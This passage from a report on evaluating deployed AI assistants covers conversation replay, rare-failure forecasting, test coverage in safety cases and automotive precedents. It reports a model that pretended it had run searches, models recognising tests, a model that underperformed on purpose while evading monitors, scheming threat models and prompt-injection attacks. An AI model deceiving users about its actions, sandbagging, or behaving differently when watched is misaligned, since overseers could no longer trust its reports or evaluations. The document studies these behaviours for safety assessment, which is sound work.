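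The failure of the first hypothesis matters more when deciding whether replay is worth the effort. GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, so GPT-5.2's rates were good predictions. Replay's predictions were closer than the old rates in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Replay is most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one, which a developer can't know in advance.

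The third hypothesis depends on how thoroughly the auditors search. A behavior with a true rate of 0.003% would appear about 20 times in the 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The researchers assumed that their audit finds anything that appears at least ten times, and that there are at most ten new types. Under these assumptions, the chance of missing at least one new type with a true rate of 0.003% or higher is at most 5%. The evidence for the first assumption is one case. GPT-5.1 had introduced "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The researchers later audited replayed conversations for GPT-5.1 and found that the audit would have caught this behavior before release.

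Calculator hacking also produced the largest error for GPT-5.4. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate of 11.0 was much closer.

To find out why, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations. Since these are the right conversations, any difference from the real rate must come mainly from the replay environment, such as tools that work differently. They also compared GPT-5.4's replayed behavior on GPT-5.2's conversations with its replayed behavior on its own, which isolates the effect of using older conversations. The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that their sampling software differed from the production software, and they have since fixed this.

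In the invented service, errors of this size matter more than sampling error. If the replay understated the failure rate by a factor of 21, the true bound would be 0.25%, or 126,000 conversations a month, instead of 0.012%. The developer can check for such an error before release by replaying the current model on its own recent conversations and comparing the replayed failure rate with the rate in the logs.

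Outsiders can run a weaker version of this method on public data. Predictions based on 100,000 WildChat conversations per model were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent OpenAI data. The WildChat predictions identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most connected with agents, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, than for the others.

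The study also gives evidence that replayed conversations don't look like tests. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read transcripts and judged whether each was a test or real use. Another monitor looked for "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how someone is overseeing or grading it.

| Source of the transcripts | Judged to be a test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Replay | 5.12% | 0.076% |
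| Traditional evaluations | 98.9% to 100% | 0.84% to 76% |

The judge mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Its success doesn't prove that models behave differently in traditional evaluations. But the similarity between replay and real use removes one reason to distrust a clean replay.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that replay can't find very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a replay of one million. The invented service would still produce about five such failures a month. To show that the rate is below one in 10 million, the developer would need 30 million replays with no failures.

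### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A model's responses to the same prompt vary, so a prompt that passes one replay might still produce an unsafe response on the thousandth. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely response to each request, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled responses to each, it answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once.

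*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces a given behavior. The failure rate is the average of these probabilities over traffic. Measuring them gives the developer information even when no response has failed yet, because a prompt with a 1% chance of failure is a stronger warning than one with a one-in-a-million chance.

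Their method uses the prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities to forecast the highest probability in a larger set. If *P* is the highest elicitation probability expected among *n* prompts, they find that −ln *P* tends to fall as a power of *n*, which is a straight line on log-log axes. The method fits this line to the ten highest values in the evaluation and extends it to larger *n*. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, gives reasons to expect this pattern for many distributions.

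Suppose the highest probability among 1,000 prompts is 0.1%, and the tenth highest, which shows what to expect from the top prompt in 100, is 0.01%. Then −ln *P* falls from 9.21 to 6.91, or by a quarter, when the number of prompts grows tenfold. If it keeps falling by a quarter for each further tenfold increase, the forecasts are:

| Number of prompts | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
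| 1,000 (observed) | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3 and 3.5 models, using generated prompts that asked how to make dangerous chemical or biological substances. To save computation, in most tests they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. Each forecast depends on only ten values, so it is sensitive to which prompts are in the evaluation.

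Estimating a small elicitation probability by repeated sampling takes many samples. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number by a factor of 10 to 20. They alter the model's internal signals to make harmful responses more common, then weight each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The average of these weights, with harmless responses counted as zero, estimates the original model's failure probability. With this method, 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. However, it requires access to the model's internals. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that it also causes many failures during the evaluation, which could be dangerous for agents that can do severe damage. The paper's alternative is to train agents so that their worst cases are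 easier to forecast.

Angell and colleagues also found that ordinary rewording can change a prompt's failure probability by several orders of magnitude, so the probability measured for one prompt is a poor guide even to its paraphrases.

These forecasts don't solve the problem of untested traffic, because Jones and colleagues assume that the evaluation prompts and the later ones come from the same distribution. Unlike a hand-written suite, a random sample of traffic can satisfy this assumption while traffic stays the same. They also tested their forecasts on at most 1,000 times as many prompts as the evaluation contained, whereas the invented developer would have to extrapolate 2,000-fold, from 25,000 replayed conversations to 50 million a month.

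## What a coverage number can support in a safety case

The hypothetical developer now has an untested share of 12% and several bounds on the failure rate. To justify releasing the assistant, the developer has to put these results into a safety case, where other people can check each step of the argument.

A claim is a statement that the safety case is meant to establish, such as "fewer than one conversation in 2,000 will contain an unsafe response". Evidence is what people measured or observed. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence supports the claim. A defeater is a reason the argument may fail, for example that the test cases were easier than real conversations.

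Safety engineers complain that work on AI safety cases sometimes leaves out the argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives the example of a published template that offers only evidence for its claim that there is no risk from new kinds of cyberattack. A safety case can easily make the same mistake with a coverage number, by presenting "we tested 88% of traffic" as a reason to believe that the assistant is safe, even though it describes the inputs and not the responses.

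### A short argument for the invented service

Suppose the company decides in advance to accept unsafe responses in at most 0.05% of conversations. The developer claims that the assistant will stay within this limit next month, and supports the claim with four smaller ones.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | A possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The suite has a matching case for about 88% of traffic | 8,800 of 10,000 random conversations matched a case | The matching rule groups conversations that need different tests |
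| The assistant rarely fails on this traffic | All 8,000 suite cases passed | The cases are easier than real conversations |
| The assistant rarely fails on the other 12% | All 1,200 unmatched conversations passed on replay | The judges miss some failures |
| Next month's traffic will be similar | Figures from one month predicted those of a later month | The company connects a new tool |

If all four claims hold, the failure rate is below 0.033% with 95% confidence, as calculated earlier. Without the replay of unmatched conversations, the worst-case failure rate is 12.03%, far above the limit. The developer can therefore use the coverage number to see how much of the conclusion depends on that replay.

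A bad matching rule would raise the worst-case failure rate even more. If language and tools matter so much that the developer should have used the finest rule, 55% of traffic has no matching case. The replayed conversations represent 12 of those 55 percentage points, because a conversation with no match at the middle level has none at the finest level either. The remaining 43% of traffic has no relevant test, so the worst-case failure rate rises to about 43%.

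No matching rule is exactly right, so a safety case needs an argument that the chosen rule is good enough. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) borrow the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term "felicitous falsehood" for a simplification that is true enough for the decision at hand. They tried their method on a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots working alongside people. They found that one of the most valuable additions to normal safety-case practice was to search for such simplifications and ask whether each was true enough. The middle-level rule might be true enough for a decision to release a text-only assistant in English, but not for a decision to let the assistant make payments.

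Tests can also be sound yet provide little evidence about real use. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) reviews a published case in which Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. DeepMind reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and an awareness of its own situation, and test tasks indicated that Gemini lacked at least one of them. The reviewers judged that the results moderately support claims about performance on those tasks, but only weakly support claims about what the model could do in deployment.

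DeepMind itself listed several defeaters (reasons its safety argument might fail), but the reviewers object that it neither quantified the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable. When a doubt concerns particular kinds of input, their share of traffic can help quantify the risk. For example, if a reviewer distrusts the tests of medical questions, and such questions make up 10% of the hypothetical service's traffic, the doubt affects five million conversations a month.

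### Conclusions that the number supports

A coverage number can support a statement of scope, such as "in June, 88% of consumer conversations were of a kind with at least one test case, under the middle-level rule". Such a statement needs only a random sample of the named traffic and correct matching, with no assumption about how the assistant behaves.

Stating how coverage was counted can clarify what a safety case covers. The reviewers of DeepMind's case couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees. They also couldn't tell whether the case covered the language model alone or the model with its tools, memory and safeguards. To count coverage, a developer must first decide whose traffic to sample and, if the counting rule includes tools, list them.

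A critic can use the coverage number to refute a claim that testing was complete. The external review recommends building counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case is inadequate. A counter-case based on coverage depends on the premise that some unmatched conversations differ from tested ones in a way that could affect safety. A rule that sorts conversations too coarsely doesn't weaken the argument, because merging kinds gives a lower bound on the true gap, as Pal and colleagues point out. But if the rule is too fine, the developer can reply that a request for a soup recipe in Swahili needs no test of its own. So the critic should show some of the unmatched conversations as well as the percentage.

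The developer can also use the number to decide where to add tests. Suppose the 1,200 unmatched conversations fall into 400 kinds, and the 40 most common kinds account for 600 of the conversations. Adding test cases for those 40 kinds would cut the untested share from 12% to about 6%, which the developer should confirm on a fresh sample. This assumes that the result for one conversation helps predict the results for others of its kind, which the developer can check by holding out some cases.

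Traffic shouldn't determine the whole testing budget. Dong and colleagues distinguish assessment testing, which estimates how reliable a system will be in use, from debug testing, which looks for as many faults as possible. Coverage is a guide to assessment testing. A developer who followed only coverage would write very few tests about attacks, so finding faults needs a separate budget.

Finally, a rise in the untested share can trigger a new evaluation. The hypothetical developer might sample 2,000 conversations a month and reopen the safety case whenever more than 15% match nothing in the evaluation suite. If the true share stays at 12%, a monthly sample will almost never exceed that limit by chance. If it rises to 17%, a single sample will exceed the limit about 99% of the time. This works only if the developer keeps the same suite and matching rule, so that the months are comparable,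 and someone has the authority to act on the result.

Feakins and colleagues stress that a safety case should be maintained from the start of development until the system is retired. They also warn against turning its arguments into rigid standards and against "paper safety", in which the document approves a decision without scrutiny. Exceeding 15% should therefore start an investigation, but staying below it shouldn't count as approval. A new tool or user group should prompt a reassessment before the next sample.

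### Unknown scenarios in automated driving

Carmakers have a standard for a similar problem, ISO 21448, which covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that the standard deals with hazards that come from incomplete requirements or the technical limits of a system. For example, a camera might work exactly as designed and still fail to recognize an overturned truck.

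The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they cause hazardous behavior. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the goal is to minimize the scenarios that are both unknown and hazardous. The usual diagram shows the groups as areas, but *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) notes that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios, not the risk they pose. According to the same paper, the standard requires engineers to evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly and to use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough.

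The invented developer's evidence has a similar structure, with suite cases for the kinds of conversation that testers thought of and random replay for the rest. But some untested traffic may be of kinds the developer already knew about. If 1,000 of the 1,200 unmatched conversations fit a kind on the developer's list, then 10% of traffic is known but untested, and the remaining 200 conversations, or 2% of traffic, are of kinds that nobody had listed. The developer could have written cases for the 10% without looking at any logs.

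ISO 21448 bases approval on risk, not on the fraction of scenarios covered. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes the process. If some risk remains after the hazard analysis, engineers set criteria for how much is acceptable, then plan tests to show that the system meets them. After release, they monitor the vehicles, partly to check whether the earlier estimate of the remaining risk was accurate. An AI developer who followed this precedent would set a limit on harm and use coverage to plan the tests.

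The precedent also has weaknesses. The standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk, but engineers still have to find out how many hazardous scenarios exist and how often they occur. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if hazardous events have a heavy-tailed distribution, finding enough of them may be too expensive. Suppose the invented service has 10,000 kinds of dangerous conversation, each occurring once in 10 million conversations. Together they make up 0.1% of traffic, or 50,000 conversations a month. If the developer found and fixed 1,000 of them, 45,000 dangerous conversations a month would remain.

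One way to avoid this search is to argue that the unknown cases don't matter, which *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) calls a coverage argument. An engineer argues that nearly all safety-relevant cases are known or similar enough to known ones, and then assumes that errors on other inputs don't affect safety. The 88% figure can't support this argument because it describes all traffic, most of which is harmless. The developer would need the untested share of safety-relevant conversations. In the earlier stratified sample, 30% of the conversations that a filter had marked as possibly dangerous were untested, compared with 12% overall.

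### Conclusions that need other evidence

Even very high coverage can't show that rare, severe harm is absent. In the invented service, a kind of conversation that makes up one in 10 million occurs about five times a month, but a sample of 10,000 has only a 0.1% chance of including it. Even if the developer reduced the untested share to 0.01%, that share could contain 1,000 such kinds.

Testers can cover dangers that haven't appeared in the logs. For example, they can write a case about nerve agents even if no user has asked about them. The safety argument then depends on the threat model, which is the developer's account of how harm could occur. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats the sufficiency of its threat modeling as a separate claim. Its listed limitations include the possibility of misalignment that appears only in certain contexts and is harder to find, and more harmful, than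 Anthropic expects.

Threat models can leave out whole routes to harm. DeepMind assumed that human employees under normal oversight can't cause severe harm, so an AI model would need exceptional stealth to do so. The external reviewers cited the CrowdStrike outage of 2024 as a counterexample, in which one faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The outage required no stealth, only access to an important system whose ordinary controls failed. By any count, that update would have been a negligible share of the company's work.

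Coverage also can't show that a model resists attackers, because attackers choose their inputs. If only 0.01% of ordinary traffic is untested, an attacker can still send nothing but conversations from that 0.01%. A random sample of logs will include common real attacks, but a new jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its safety training, can spread within a day.

Letting attackers try repeatedly gives better evidence. OpenAI reports that the security company Gray Swan tested GPT-6 Astra with attacks that hide instructions in material an agent reads. The attacks' estimated success rate over 15 attempts per scenario was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The result depends on how good the attacks are and how many attempts are allowed, but not on how common such attacks are in traffic.

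A test case counts toward coverage even if the model passed only because it recognized that it was being tested. In audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's investigators linked internal signs of such recognition to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts. The blogger cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic says little about how, or how much, this recognition changed the model's behavior.

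OpenAI's replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks partly checks whether Astra's awareness of being tested explains its improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehavior than GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 57% fewer after OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model's reasoning showed such awareness. This suggests that awareness doesn't explain the improvement, although the check can't detect awareness that a model leaves out of its written reasoning.

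Replay makes the assistant less likely to recognize test cases, but the coverage number still doesn't measure recognition. The untested share would be 12% whether the assistant recognized none of the suite's cases or all of them.

The number can also stay the same when the assistant gains a new tool. If the developer connected the assistant to users' email tomorrow, the middle-level rule would still give an untested share of 12%, because that rule ignores tools. The developer could switch to a rule that counts tools and recalculate the share after a limited release. Until then, the safety case has to cover the email tool with targeted tests or restrictions on what the assistant may do.

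New users cause a similar problem. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues observe that companies building on a frontier model would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, which developers don't currently provide. Even if a developer published one, coverage of consumer chats would be of little use to a company that wants the model to write code for robots, which needs a count based on its own requests. OpenAI similarly treats Astra's results on employees' coding tasks as evidence about internal risk, not as a direct measure of safety for outside users.

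Comparing test inputs with deployment traffic can't reveal whether the judges miss failures. Astra, when instructed to underperform on tests without being caught, could evade monitors designed to detect this. A suite might contain hundreds of cases of one kind of traffic and still provide almost no evidence about it if the judges miss the failures. The developer can plant unsafe responses, as described earlier, and count a kind as tested only if the judges catch at least, say, 90% of them. If the judges fell short on kinds that make up 5% of traffic, the developer would report 17% as untested instead of 12%. This makes the number more accurate, but it doesn't show whether the judges would catch types of failure that nobody thought to plant.

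Untested shares can be fairly compared between systems only if the same rule was used to sort conversations. If a competitor reports an untested share of 5% after sorting by broad topic, the fair comparison is with the invented service's 1% at that level, not its 12%. OpenAI similarly warns that scores in its older system cards aren't directly comparable with new ones because its policies, graders and datasets have changed. Two companies could agree on a public rule, apply it to their own logs and compare how well their test suites cover their own traffic, but the better-covered system might still fail more often.

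### Weighting kinds by harm

The ordinary untested share treats a missed recipe request and a missed threat of violence as equally important. Pal and colleagues propose a risk-weighted version, in which a number *w*(*k*) represents how much harm is at stake in kind *k*. Dividing by the total for all traffic turns it into a share:

harm-weighted untested share = (sum of *p*(*k*) × *w*(*k*) over untested kinds)/(sum of *p*(*k*) × *w*(*k*) over all kinds).

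In the earlier shop example, delivery questions make up 90% of traffic, refund requests 9% and threats 1%. Suppose deliveries and refunds each have a weight of 1. The result then depends on the weight for threats:

| Weight for threats | Harm-weighted untested share if the suite omits threats | If it omits deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 90% |
| 10 | 9% | 83% |
| 100 | 50% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 8% |

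The suite without threats looks better when threats have a weight of 10 and worse when they have a weight of 100. Whoever chooses the weight can therefore determine which suite looks better, and the traffic data doesn't show which weight is right.

The weights need their own evidence, such as records of past incidents or estimates from several experts who haven't seen the coverage results. People can disagree even about what counts as severe harm. DeepMind's safety case didn't define it, so the external reviewers adopted their own thresholds, including losses above $1 billion from a single incident. An assessor with a lower threshold would give high weights to many more kinds of traffic.

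Weighting by severity alone may also be too simple. Automotive engineers traditionally rate a hazard by its severity, how often people encounter the situation, and whether someone can still prevent the harm. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) criticizes ISO 21448 because its initial risk evaluation leaves out how often the situation occurs and reduces the other two factors to yes-or-no judgments. In the formula above, *p*(*k*) already measures how often a kind occurs, so the weight should reflect both how bad a failure would be and whether a safeguard or the user could still stop the harm. For example, a user may not notice a wrong dose as easily as a wrong answer about a recipe.

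Even these weights don't include the probability that the system fails. Using them to represent expected harm assumes that the system fails equally often on every kind of traffic, and the developer has no test results to support this for untested kinds.

Large weights also make the estimate unstable. Suppose the invented suite has no cases for a kind of conversation that occurs once in a million conversations, and this kind has a weight of one million while everything else has a weight of 1. The true harm-weighted untested share is 56%. But about 99% of samples of 10,000 conversations would include none of this kind and give an estimate of around 12%. Nearly all the other samples would include exactly one and give around 99%. The developer should sample possibly dangerous conversations separately, and report the unweighted share alongside results for several sets of weights.

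### Lowering the number without better tests

A company under pressure to report high coverage can easily raise the number without running new tests. It can merge kinds until almost everything matches, or leave out a difficult part of its traffic. In the earlier example with business customers, 15.6% of all conversations were untested, and excluding those customers lowers the figure to 12%.

Trivial tests are harder to spot. The 400 untested kinds in the invented sample include questions about medicine doses, and someone could cover that kind with a case that only asks how to read the label on throat lozenges. One easy case for each of the 400 kinds would lower the untested share to about 2.4%, just as 400 demanding cases would. Requiring five cases per kind wouldn't solve the problem, because all five could be easy.

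A better safeguard is to draw new cases at random from logged conversations of each kind, so that they are about as difficult as real use. The developer can also compare how often the assistant fails on existing cases and on logged conversations. If the assistant passes every suite case in a group of kinds but fails 3% of logged conversations from the same group, the suite cases are probably too easy. An outside reviewer should choose the conversations for this check, since the people who wrote the suite have an interest in the result.

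Even an honest team with a coverage target will naturally start with the kinds of traffic that are easiest to test, and those may be the ones where failures matter least.

### A minimum report

A reader can't interpret "12% untested" without knowing how the developer calculated it. For the invented service, a short table would be enough:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Unit | One conversation, classified by its riskiest request |
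| Period | June |
| Exclusions | Business customers, who account for 20% of the company's traffic |
| Matching rule | Topic and type of request; 2,000 kinds; ignores language and tools; fixed before sampling |
| Suite | 8,000 cases, final before sampling |
| Sample | 10,000 conversations, drawn uniformly at random |
| Untested share | 12.0%, with a 95% interval from 11.4% to 12.6% |
| Results at other levels | 1% by broad topic; 55% with language and tools included |
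| Tests per kind | Four on average; 35% of traffic is in kinds with fewer than five |
| Matching errors | None in 500 conversations that reviewers checked |
| Valid until | The next monthly count, or the connection of a new tool |

The entry for tests per kind shows how much of the covered traffic is in kinds with only a few test cases. The 35% includes the 12% of traffic in kinds with no cases, so another 23% is in kinds with one to four cases.

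The developer can publish all of this without releasing any conversations or test cases. For evidence that must stay confidential, the external review of DeepMind's case recommends that developers say it exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers. Those reviewers could apply the matching rule to a few hundred conversations and see whether they get similar results.

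Recent system cards provide some of these items, but usually for failure rates instead of coverage. The safety, robustness and alignment sections of OpenAI's Astra card don't give the share of traffic that its tests cover. Six days after publication, OpenAI revised the card to add that finding no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability in other settings. Anthropic notes in its card for Claude Opus 5.5 that the model gave harmless responses to single messages slightly less often than Claude Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. Readers would need to know what share of traffic such requests make up to work out how many conversations this affects.

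The replay of Astra on internal coding tasks comes closest to reporting everything in the table above. OpenAI gives the unit, the number of tasks and the number of serious flags, which was 34 for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It used only tasks that included at least one tool call and whose conversation and files it could reconstruct. But it doesn't report the period or the share of all coding tasks that met these conditions. If only half did, for example, the replay would provide no direct evidence about the other half.
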